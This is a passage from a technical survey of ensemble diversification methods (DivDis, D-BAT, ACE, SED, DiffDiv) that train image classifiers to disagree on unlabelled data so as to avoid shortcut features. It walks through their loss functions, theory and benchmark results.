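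Lee and colleagues chose mutual information as the measure because two heads that always disagree may still use the same feature. For example, a head that reverses a background classifier's answers still classifies by background. If a target set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree on half the pictures. Their predictions are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

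A head that answers "cow" for every target picture is useless, but it also has zero mutual information with the other head, because its answers don't help predict the other's. The third term in the loss prevents this collapse by penalizing the KL divergence, a kind of distance, between a head's overall label proportions and the expected ones. If the user expects equal numbers of cows and camels, a head that always answers "cow" has a penalty of ln 2, again 0.693. When Lee and colleagues removed this term on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5%. On two CelebA-CC tasks, removing it made almost no difference.

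The third term does not rule out every useless head. A head that assigned each label a probability of 50% on every target picture would have the expected proportions and zero mutual information. To do this while also fitting the source labels, it would have to tell target pictures from source pictures.

In a toy task with points on a plane, the source data filled two opposite quadrants and the target data filled all four. The two heads first learned nearly the same boundary, which fitted the source labels. As the mutual information fell, one head began to divide the points by their horizontal position and the other by their vertical position. A version with 20 linear heads covered the range of boundaries between these two, including the diagonal. A training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one because the network processes two batches.

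### The worst case on unlabelled data

D-BAT starts from an upper bound on an existing model's target error. Let h₁ be a trained model, and let L(h, h′) be the share of target images on which h and h′ disagree. If h* is the correct function on the target, then h₁'s target error is L(h₁, h*), which can't be computed without target labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function is optimal on both the source and the target, and h* can stand for that function. It then belongs to H, the set of functions that fit the source data, so

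L(h₁, h*) ≤ max L(h₁, h₂) over all h₂ in H

The right-hand side needs only source labels and unlabelled target pictures. It is the worst case for h₁, where the true labels come from the function that fits the source data but disagrees with h₁ most. D-BAT tries to find this function and keeps it as a second model.

Suppose half of the target pictures show an animal on its usual ground and half show it on the other kind. If h₁ is the background classifier, its error is 50%. Any function that fits the source should agree with h₁ on the usual pictures, so the largest possible disagreement is also 50% and the limit is exact. The animal classifier reaches it. If h₁ is the animal classifier instead, its error is 0, but the limit is still 50% because the background classifier also fits the source. The limit therefore doesn't show which model uses the shortcut, though D-BAT finds the other model whichever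 one it starts with.

To make this trainable, Pagliardini and colleagues replace the requirement to fit the source perfectly with an ordinary training loss, and they minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement:

min over h₂ of L_source(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. For two labels, the agreement on one unlabelled picture is

A = −ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

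where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels would differ if someone drew one from each model's probabilities independently. If both models give "cow" 0.9, this chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If the first model is undecided, at 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second predicts, so there is no pressure to disagree with it.

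Training begins with an ordinary ERM model. Each later model learns from the labelled data with a penalty for agreeing with any earlier one. Training two models together was less stable and tended to produce two complicated solutions, neither of them the simplest. Pagliardini and colleagues want to keep the simplest solution because nobody knows in advance whether it is the spurious one.

Teney and colleagues had found the opposite, that training models together worked better. The results probably differ because the methods use different penalties. A model that switches to another pixel of the same digit has a different gradient but makes the same predictions, so it satisfies the gradient penalty but not D-BAT's.

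*Agree to Disagree* proves that D-BAT finds the second feature in an idealised case (Theorem 3.1). Let C be the ground and S the animal's shape, each with the value 0 or 1. In the source data, C, S and the label are always equal, and the first model predicts C. The unlabelled data contain the two combinations missing from the source, (C, S) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal numbers. The second model will then predict S and ignore C.

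On (1, 0) the first model predicts 1, so the penalty is lowest when the second predicts 0. On (0, 1) the first predicts 0, so the second should predict 1. The second model's answer equals S in both cases. The source labels determine its answers for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which also equal S.

The theorem depends on the unlabelled data containing these new combinations, since without them the penalty could not favor shape.

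It also depends on having only four possible inputs. This makes a model that follows the ground on the source combinations and reverses its answer on the new ones the same function as a model that follows shape. With photographs the two can differ, because a network might, for example, recognise the unlabelled pictures by their lighting and reverse its answers only on those. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

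### Opposite or independent

DivDis and D-BAT define the difference between two models in different ways. The table gives both penalties for a balanced set of target pictures. The mutual information values for DivDis are for fully confident heads, and the D-BAT values are for models that each give their answer a probability of 0.9.

| Pair of models | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
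| Always the same answer | 0.693 | 1.71 |
| Always opposite answers | 0.693 | 0.20 |
| Independent answers | 0 | 0.96 |

Pagliardini and colleagues use a version of the toy task with points on a plane to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. Their unlabelled points fill only the two quadrants missing from the source. If the first model divides the plane with a horizontal line, a vertical line gives the opposite answer for every unlabelled point. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for this vertical line, which relies only on the other feature, while mutual information is lowest for a diagonal line that mixes the two features.

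In Lee and colleagues' toy task, the unlabelled points lie in all four quadrants, and the horizontal and vertical lines are independent on those points. The objection therefore holds when every unlabelled example breaks the shortcut, but not when half of them do. D-BAT can also find the second feature in the half-and-half case, but its penalty then pushes the models to disagree on ordinary examples too. Only the source loss counteracts this, so a large α could make the second model misclassify pictures that both features classify correctly.

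D-BAT's penalty is a sum over individual pictures, so it works with small batches, whereas mutual information depends on proportions across many pictures and needs a target batch large enough to estimate them.

### Results with a complete correlation

Both methods do best when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble and 33.4% for the gradient penalty. Using target labels to select the better member of the plain ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so DivDis's advantage did not come from selection alone.

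The comparison with the gradient penalty is not quite fair. Every method had two heads or members, whereas Teney and colleagues used at least eight, and DivDis also had unlabelled pictures of birds on the wrong backgrounds. The plain ensemble also scored far above the 7.0% that Lee and colleagues reported for a single ERM model. Averaging two models would not normally produce such a gain, so some training settings may have differed. But these details cannot easily explain the gap of almost 50 points.

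On MultiNLI-CC, where negation words always accompany contradictions, worst-group accuracy was 22.8% for ERM and 71.5% for DivDis. On the CelebA-CC task with lipstick as the shortcut, it was 57.0% for ERM and 85.6% for DivDis. DivDis also learned more than two features. With four heads, it scored 75.1% on the house numbers in the collages and 66.1% on the clothing, about as well as 16 models trained with the gradient penalty. It scored about the same on the larger collages, where the gradient penalty had failed. However, DivDis could compare its heads on unlabelled collages whose four blocks did not match, and the gradient penalty does not use such data.

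D-BAT's results come from the better of two models, chosen on validation data. In this table, the unlabelled pictures come from the same distribution as the test data.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit stacked with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% |

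In the first three datasets, the shortcut predicts every training label, and ERM does little better than random guessing. In the coloured digits dataset, for example, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. D-BAT's second model learned the shape. D-BAT did less well on MNIST-CIFAR, where vehicles are harder to recognise and the network was small. DivDis scored over 75% on a similar task.

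### Results on less extreme data

The ordinary Waterbirds training data contain exceptions to the shortcut, and D-BAT improved accuracy there by only 2.7 points. That gain is in average accuracy on a balanced test set, so it isn't comparable with DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. On Office-Home, the gain of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object and no single known shortcut, so a second model can disagree with the first in many ways, most of which are probably no more accurate.

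Results on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, are the best evidence that these methods can help with a shift that researchers did not construct. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled tissue images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different hospital. DivDis reached 90.4% with unlabelled images from the validation hospital. Lee and colleagues reported 82.5% for the 2022 version of the gradient method, and 86.7% for the strongest of the other methods in their comparison that also used unlabelled images.

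It is less clear why D-BAT helped on Camelyon17. Pagliardini and colleagues tried several values of α and found that 0.000001 worked best. With that value, an average penalty of 1.71 adds less than 0.000002 to the loss. A term this small could have much influence only once the model had fitted the source labels almost perfectly, bringing the main loss close to zero. The researchers explain that large networks need a small α because these networks can easily find artificial ways to disagree. But the experiment does not show which feature the second model learned, and no one has labelled the shortcut in these images.

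The chest X-rays offer a more direct test because researchers know that the shortcut is the chest drain. Lee and colleagues used DivDis to detect collapsed lungs and measured results separately for patients with and without a drain. The AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 for patients without a drain and hardly changed for patients with one (0.904 to 0.902). DivDis improved detection in the patients for whom the shortcut fails, but it narrowed the gap between the two groups by only about a tenth.

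Averaging the two D-BAT models kept most of the benefit on the natural datasets. The average scored 91.9% on Camelyon17 and 87.5% on Waterbirds, slightly below the better single model, and 52.7% on Office-Home, slightly above it. Pagliardini and colleagues did not report averages for the completely correlated datasets. On those datasets, one model follows the shortcut and the other doesn't, so they would give conflicting answers on examples where the shortcut fails.

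Those conflicts can signal that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabelled data, and tested them on pictures from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, although none of the classes they could choose was correct. D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7, and their accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

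Later methods use disagreement mainly to detect outliers. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to disagree on unlabelled data and treats examples with inconsistent predictions as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) needs no separate unlabelled data. It blurs a random 30% of the training images and trains the heads to classify the clear images correctly and to differ on the blurred ones.

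### More than two labels

According to its derivation, D-BAT should maximise the share of pictures on which two models give different answers. This share changes in jumps, so gradient training can't maximise it directly and needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if optimising it also optimises the real quantity, given unlimited data and a model that can express any function. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing surrogates are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels.

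One of these surrogates averages −ln p over all the labels that the first model did not choose, where p is the second model's probability for each label. Marchant and colleagues propose a new surrogate. If the first model predicts "cow", it is −ln(1 − q), where q is the second model's probability for "cow".

| Second model's probabilities | Answer | Older surrogate | New surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
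| Cow 0.01, camel 0.98, dog 0.01 | Camel | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| Cow 0.40, camel 0.30, dog 0.30 | Cow | 1.20 | 0.51 |

The older surrogate has a lower loss for the model that agrees with the first model, because its loss is lower when probability is spread evenly over the other labels. The new surrogate depends only on the probability assigned to "cow", and Marchant and colleagues proved that it is consistent when combined with cross-entropy on the source data. With two labels, the older surrogates and the new one are equivalent.

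D-BAT uses a different loss from the two in the proof. Marchant and colleagues note that this loss has no formal guarantee of consistency, which is weaker than showing that it fails. With more than two labels, D-BAT groups them into the first model's answer and everything else, then applies the two-label formula. This formula reduces to the new surrogate, −ln(1 − p), when the first model is completely certain of its answer, but differs from it when the first model is unsure. The concern therefore applies mainly to datasets with many labels, such as Office-Home, and probably doesn't explain much of D-BAT's performance there.

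The new surrogate found more disagreement than one older surrogate in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset and model. It also raised the AUC of a test for harmful distribution shifts from 0.821 to 0.908 when only ten target examples were available. Marchant and colleagues did not use it to train diverse ensembles, so its effect on shortcut learning remains untested. A consistent surrogate guarantees only that the models disagree as much as possible, and a model can do that without learning the core feature.

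### ImageNet

Most of these experiments used small images or only two labels. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tested the methods on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels and about 1.3 million training images. They implemented DivDis and D-BAT themselves and used artistic renditions of ImageNet objects as the unlabelled data. To save computation, every ensemble member started from the same pretrained network and trained only its last two layers.

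On a test set of difficult photographs, DivDis scored 36.3% and D-BAT 37.8%, compared with 37.9% for a single model and 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble of five. Five D-BAT models gave fewer different answers per image than the ordinary ensemble on slightly corrupted images (an average of 1.04 versus 1.09), but more on pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels (1.91 versus 1.23). Accuracy may have failed to improve because freezing most of the network left too few features to choose from. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained the D-BAT models simultaneously, which the method's inventors advise against.

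Rubinstein and colleagues then applied D-BAT's penalty to the training images, giving more weight to those that were hard for the ensemble. Under the same restrictions, this ensemble scored 43.0% on the difficult photographs without any unlabelled data. They also changed how often each pair of models was compared. That change alone sometimes increased diversity, so the choice of images may not account for the whole gain.

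## How much disagreement to demand, and on which data

DivDis rewards independent answers on the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT rewards opposite ones. How often the two desired models, an animal classifier and a background classifier, disagree depends on the pictures. If nearly every unlabelled cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, the two models agree on almost all of them. A method that demands more disagreement can then get it only if a model misclassifies the animal or the background.

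The mix rate is the share of target pictures on which the candidate hypotheses disagree. Suppose 1,000 target pictures show 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The animal and background classifiers disagree on the last 100, so the mix rate is 0.1. Benoit and colleagues instead use the spurious ratio, the share of pictures that the shortcut labels correctly. The background classifier is right about 900 of these pictures, so the spurious ratio is 0.9. With two hypotheses, one of them correct, the mix rate and spurious ratio add to 1. At a mix rate of 0 the shortcut is always right on the target data, and at 1 it is always wrong. At 0.5, if the labels are balanced, it carries no information about the label.

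### Which mix rate suits which method

Pagliardini and colleagues used a toy task with points on a plane to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of difference. Benoit and colleagues later proved a more general result about the same kind of task (Proposition 1), which shows that each penalty is right for a different mix rate.

The points lie in a square centered on zero. The core feature is the horizontal position, so the correct label is 1 for points right of center and 0 for points left of it. The shortcut is the vertical position, with label 1 for points below the center and 0 for points above it. All the labelled points are in the upper left and lower right quadrants, where the two rules agree. The unlabelled points come from the other two quadrants, where the rules disagree, plus a varying number from the first two. Every hypothesis is a straight line through the center,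 and the first model uses the shortcut, so its line is horizontal. The proposition gives the second model's line under each method. To compare the penalties alone, Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis's models one after another, as D-BAT does.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled points | Second model with DivDis's penalty | Second model with D-BAT's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagonal line, a mixture of both features | Vertical line, the core feature |
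| 0.5 | Vertical line, the core feature | Horizontal line with the answers reversed |

DivDis's penalty requires the second model to disagree with the first on half of the unlabelled points. The correct rule disagrees with the first model on a share m of these points, called the mix rate, so the second model can match the correct rule only when m is 0.5. When m is 0.5 or more, the second model's line makes an angle of 90° − arctan((2m − 1)/m) with the horizontal, which is 90° at a mix rate of 0.5, 56° at 0.75 and 45° at 1. The second model then mislabels a share m − 0.5 of the unlabelled points, which is a quarter at 0.75 and half at 1.

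D-BAT's penalty requires the second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled point. At a mix rate of 1, the correct rule does this. At 0.5, half of the unlabelled points lie where the source labels require the models to agree. The proof assumes fully confident models, for which the penalty on a single agreement is −ln 0, which is infinite. The penalty therefore overrides the source labels, and the second model reverses the shortcut and gets the training data wrong. In theory this happens at any mix rate below 1. With ordinary, less confident classifiers, the second model's decision boundary rotated gradually from the core feature towards the reversed shortcut as the mix rate fell.

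The pattern also appeared in images. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit is a shortcut for classifying the vehicle, Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate, which is how often the digit and vehicle were mismatched in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 points at other rates. Neither choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate nor training more hypotheses removed the losses. As the mix rate approached 0, both methods fell to random guessing, because no unlabelled picture could separate the digit from the vehicle.

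The losses were much smaller on CelebA, where the label was hair color and the shortcut was gender. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted mix rate, but lost less than two points at the other's best setting. D-BAT had no advantage over DivDis even at a mix rate of 1. The 30-point losses came from a small network on artificial images, so they are probably close to a worst case.

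### When the correct pair has the higher loss

Proposition 1 covers mix rates from 0.5 to 1. Many real targets probably fall below that range, since a shortcut that was reliable in training may still work for most new examples.

The 1,000 pictures with a mix rate of 0.1 show what happens to DivDis there. An animal classifier and a background classifier both answer "cow" for 450 pictures and both answer "camel" for 450. They give each of the two conflicting pairs of answers for 50. Each classifier labels half of the pictures "cow", so independent classifiers would give each pair of answers for 250. The mutual information is

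2 · 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 · 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats

DivDis's penalty therefore favors two independent classifiers over the correct pair. Independent classifiers would have to disagree on 500 pictures, while the correct pair disagrees on 100. At least 400 of the 500 would be ordinary pictures, such as a cow on grass, and on each of these, one head would be wrong. The source labels discourage such mistakes because ordinary target pictures resemble the training pictures. But a network that can tell source pictures from target pictures can make the mistakes only on the target pictures. The resulting pair would fit the source labels as well as the correct pair and have a lower total loss.

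The next table gives the penalties of the correct pair when the labels are balanced. The DivDis values are for fully confident models, and the D-BAT values are for models that give each answer a probability of 0.9.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

At this level of confidence, D-BAT's penalty can't go below 0.20, so the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty in only one row for each method.

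The best mix rate for DivDis depends on how balanced the labels are. If one hypothesis labels a share a of the pictures "cow", the other labels a share b "cow", and their answers are independent, the corresponding mix rate is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This is 0.5 when a and b are both 0.5, but only 0.18 when both are 0.1. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) calculated this value for several benchmarks in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In CelebA, blond men are so rare that nearly all the exceptions to the shortcut are dark-haired women. If the unlabelled data consist only of exceptions, one hypothesis gives 98% of them the same label, and the other gives the same 98% the opposite label. The mutual information is then only about 0.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for balanced labels. If the groups were similarly unequal in Benoit and colleagues' experiment, that would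 help explain why DivDis lost so little at a mix rate of 1.

### Demanding a minimum amount of disagreement

Daniels and colleagues propose ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), in which the user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE trains two heads on one shared network to disagree on that share of the target pictures, and leaves the rest out of its loss.

1. Both heads learn the correct labels for a batch of source pictures with the usual cross-entropy loss.
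2. For each picture in a batch of target pictures, the algorithm multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance that the first answers "cow" and the second "camel". It does the same for the opposite pair of answers.
3. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, it selects the k pictures where that disagreement is most likely. The lower bound determines k. With 64 target pictures and a bound of 0.1, each kind gets 5% of the batch, or three pictures after rounding down.
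4. It treats the likely answers as if they were true labels, known as pseudo-labels. For a picture selected as "cow, camel", the first head trains towards "cow" and the second towards "camel".

Suppose that, early in training, the first head gives a desert cow a 60% probability of being a cow and the second gives it 45%. The chance that the first answers "cow" and the second "camel" is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. For a cow in a pasture, both heads give 95%, so the chance is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. The algorithm selects the desert cow, and training on it makes the first head more confident in "cow" and the second in "camel". This should also change their answers for other desert cows, so a small accidental difference between the heads can grow into two separate rules. The loss leaves out the pasture cow, so the heads aren't trained to disagree about it.

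Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero during training, so that the heads first disagree on the few clearest cases. One version of their method selects each kind of disagreement separately. Another, for data in which one kind is much rarer, selects the most likely disagreements of either kind. The choice had a large effect on accuracy, with separate selection working better on balanced data sets and combined selection working better on unbalanced ones.

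Unlike DivDis, training towards firm labels also rewards confidence. A model that answers confidently tends to have its boundary in the gaps between clusters of similar pictures. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in these gaps too. If so, rewarding confidence would favor "animal" and "ground" over a mixture of the two.

The theoretical argument for ACE uses proper scoring rules. A disagreement loss is proper if the correct pair of hypotheses achieves the lowest possible value. ACE's loss is proper exactly when the lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. If the target data contain at least k pictures on which the correct answers are "cow, camel", a correct and fully confident pair ranks those pictures first and has zero loss on them. If there are fewer than k such pictures, the k selected pictures must include one on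 which that pair answers differently, so the loss is above zero. DivDis's loss is proper only at the mix rate that independence implies, and D-BAT's only at a mix rate of 1.

This is a weak guarantee, because other pairs may also have zero loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ERM is proper in the same sense, since it has no disagreement loss. With a bound of 0.1 and a true mix rate of 0.5, two heads that disagree on only a fifth of the exceptions can fully satisfy ACE. A low bound is therefore safer but pushes the heads apart less.

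### ACE's results

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six data sets with a complete spurious correlation: a two-dimensional toy task, digits stacked with clothing, digits stacked with vehicles, Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-label version of MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For each method, they measured how accurately the two heads identified both the core feature and the shortcut, and compared this with ERM.

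With a bound of 0.1, ACE did better than every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis again reached its own highest accuracy at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. ACE is therefore still sensitive to the mix rate, but the user can adjust its bound.

D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because D-BAT starts from an ordinary model and needs that model to rely on one feature. When the two features are about equally simple, ordinary training tends to mix them, and a second model that contradicts a mixture may not use either feature alone. The comparison also put D-BAT at a disadvantage, because Daniels and colleagues tuned each method's penalty weight at mix rates mostly near 0.5 and used the same weight at the other rates.

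They also used the ordinary Waterbirds data, where the target pictures are evenly split, giving a mix rate of 0.5. The table shows the accuracy for birds and for backgrounds. They used test labels to match heads to features.

| Method | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
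| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE beats DivDis by only 3.2 points in the worst group, while DivDis's results varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE's advantage is clearer on the backgrounds, which its other head identified far more accurately than DivDis's did. ACE's two heads therefore separated the features more cleanly, although this is of little benefit to a user who only wants to classify birds.

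D-BAT's poor result is probably due more to its settings than to the method. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on the same data. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which they had chosen for the completely correlated version. The implementations may scale the penalty differently, but a 1,500-fold difference could easily be enough to make the second model misclassify ordinary pictures. When Daniels and colleagues trained one of D-BAT's models with background labels, its average accuracy for birds rose to 89.6%, which supports the idea that D-BAT needs a first model with a clean rule.

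### Setting the bound without target labels

A user rarely knows the mix rate, because finding it would require knowing both features. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with several bounds and comparing the losses on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same while the bound is below the true mix rate and rise once it is above, since the heads then have to disagree about ordinary pictures. The user would pick the highest bound before the loss rises.

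The held-out loss indicated the mix rate clearly on the stacked images and moderately well on Waterbirds and CelebA. But this search takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues chose the threshold for a "rise" after looking at the true mix rates and the test results. Nobody has shown that the same threshold works on new data.

Researchers can also use the same held-out loss, which combines labelled source data with unlabelled target data, to decide when to stop training. For ACE, this loss correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. The loss on source data alone was misleading, because lower values went with worse test results.

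Even with the right bound, the heads can learn the wrong features. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree because of something irrelevant to the task, as long as they still fit the source labels. ACE amplifies whatever disagreement is strongest at the start, so if the heads first differ on blurry pictures, it will select those pictures and train the heads to differ on them more. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent source and target pictures similarly, but did not test it.

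### How unlabelled data can create a new shortcut

In most of these experiments, the unlabelled pictures combined the same elements as the training pictures in new ways. Unlabelled pictures collected in practice may also differ from the training pictures in other ways, and the models can use those differences to disagree.

Suppose the training pictures were taken by day and the unlabelled ones at night. The first model classifies by the background. The second could do the same by day and give the opposite answer at night, as in this table.

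| Picture | First model | Second model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, day (training) | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on grass, night (unlabelled) | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| Cow on sand, night (unlabelled) | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand, day (new) | Camel | Camel | Cow |

The second model fits all the training data and disagrees with the first on every unlabelled picture, so it has the lowest possible D-BAT loss. But it has learned nothing about animals, and uses brightness as an additional shortcut to determine when to reverse the old one. If all the night pictures happened to be exceptions, the second model would classify them perfectly, and its failure would show up only on desert cows photographed by day.

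DivDis and ACE have the same weakness. With DivDis, the second model would reverse its answer on half of the night pictures instead of all of them, and with ACE it would do so on at least the share that the bound requires. Unlabelled data can also be too similar to the training data. If every night picture showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the correct pair of models would agree on all of them, and any disagreement would be a mistake. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller penalty weight when the unlabelled data resemble the training data. The ideal unlabelled pictures would differ from the training pictures only in how the features combine.

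### Unlabelled data that differ from the test data

Pagliardini and colleagues tested how far D-BAT could depart from this ideal. For MNIST-CIFAR, they replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with other objects, such as frogs and cats, and kept the zeros and ones. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. ERM scored 50.0%, so D-BAT's gain over it shrank from 23 points to 8. With digits stacked on clothing, using other types of clothing reduced accuracy less, from 94.8% to 89.0%.

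These unlabelled images do not meet the conditions of the theorem that supports D-BAT, because none of them combines a zero with a truck or a one with a car. The second model could disagree with the first by reversing the digit rule whenever the other half of the image shows no vehicle. The remaining gain suggests that this did not fully happen. Making the digit less useful on the unlabelled images may have been enough to make the network learn something about the vehicles too.

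For colored digits, Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested on the digits zero to four and used the digits five to nine, in random colors, as unlabelled data. D-BAT scored 90.1% and ERM 27.1%. On Office-Home, they used artworks as unlabelled data and tested on ordinary photographs, and the best D-BAT and ERM models both scored 51.7%.

Even unlabelled data from the test distribution may not help. In their ImageNet experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues tested DivDis on artistic renditions of objects. It scored 41.8% with those same renditions as its unlabelled data and 45.2% with difficult photographs. For D-BAT, the choice made almost no difference. ImageNet has no single known shortcut, so neither collection was designed to contain exceptions to one.

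An algorithm could also produce the unlabelled data by altering training examples. In a two-dimensional toy task, Pagliardini and colleagues moved each training point a short distance to where the two models disagreed most, then used the moved points as unlabelled data. They report that this fails for deep networks on images. These networks are so sensitive to invisible changes that an altered image can nearly always make them disagree, whatever features they use.

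### Generated pictures

A generative model can produce new pictures that still look natural. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, on the same completely correlated data as the classifiers. Their method, DiffDiv, depends on the diffusion model producing combinations absent from its training data, such as a heart in a color that only other shapes had.

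Whether this happens depends on how long the diffusion model trains. Early on, it produces many new combinations, but the images are poor. Later, the images look right and some combinations are still new. With even more training, the model reproduces its training data almost exactly, and most of the new combinations disappear. Scimeca and colleagues measured these stages on simple colored shapes, using a classifier trained on every combination. A user with completely correlated data could not train such a classifier, so they suggest instead stopping the diffusion model's training when its images make the ensemble much more diverse without greatly reducing its accuracy.

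They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images, using five penalties. For comparison, they repeated this with real images in which the features were no longer correlated. Without a penalty, every network relied on the shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that came to rely mainly on another feature, and the networks' average accuracy on data like the training set.

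| Data set and shortcut | Relying on another feature, real images | Relying on another feature, generated images | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes, color | 16% | 11% | 100% | 79% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 14% | 9% | 86% | 65% |

The generated images worked somewhat less well than the real ones, but neither moved most of the networks away from the shortcut. A network counted as relying on whichever feature best predicted its answers, even if that feature predicted them badly. Across the penalties, accuracy on the other features rose by only 0.5 to 8 points on average. The networks also became much less accurate on ordinary data, so some of the new diversity consisted of errors.

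The choice of penalty mattered as much as the images. With a penalty based on mutual information, like DivDis's, generated images moved 6% of the networks away from the shortcut on colored shapes, 2% on UTKFace and none on CelebA. Scimeca and colleagues show that diffusion models can supply some of the missing combinations, but their results do not support their claim that this is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts.

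### Disagreeing on hard training examples

On ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues avoided the need for unlabelled data by applying D-BAT's penalty to the training images. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), gives each image the weight

αₙ = (loss on image n) / (average loss in the batch)²

The loss here is the whole ensemble's. If the average loss in a batch is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8 and one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4, so the networks disagree mainly about images with a high loss. Dividing by the square of the average keeps the weights low early in training, when most images have a high loss. If the average is 2, an image with four times that loss has a weight of only 2.

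SED also saves time by comparing one random pair of networks per batch instead of every pair. For an ensemble of five, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 to 53 seconds. Random pairing also seems to explain most of SED's gain in accuracy. On difficult photographs, the ensemble scored 42.4% with random pairs and 37.6% with all pairs, while a single model scored 37.9%. Random pairing may help partly because it weakens the overall penalty.

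The benefit grew with more networks. An ensemble of 50 scored 50.6% on the difficult photographs, compared with 42.5% for an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings. But SED did not improve accuracy when Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with a much smaller one, a ResNet-18.

Too much disagreement can ruin an ensemble's accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues also used SED to detect corrupted images. In the version that detected them best, the five networks gave five different answers to nearly every image, corrupted or not, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 1%.

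The comparison on the ordinary Waterbirds data used the worst-group accuracy of ensembles of four and left out the random pairing. DivDis and D-BAT used the validation images as unlabelled data.

| Method | Best member | Average of the members' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |

SED did better than D-BAT without any extra data, so the choice of images seems to help here. DivDis still produced the best single model. These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Daniels and colleagues, whose ERM baseline was 25 points lower on the same benchmark.

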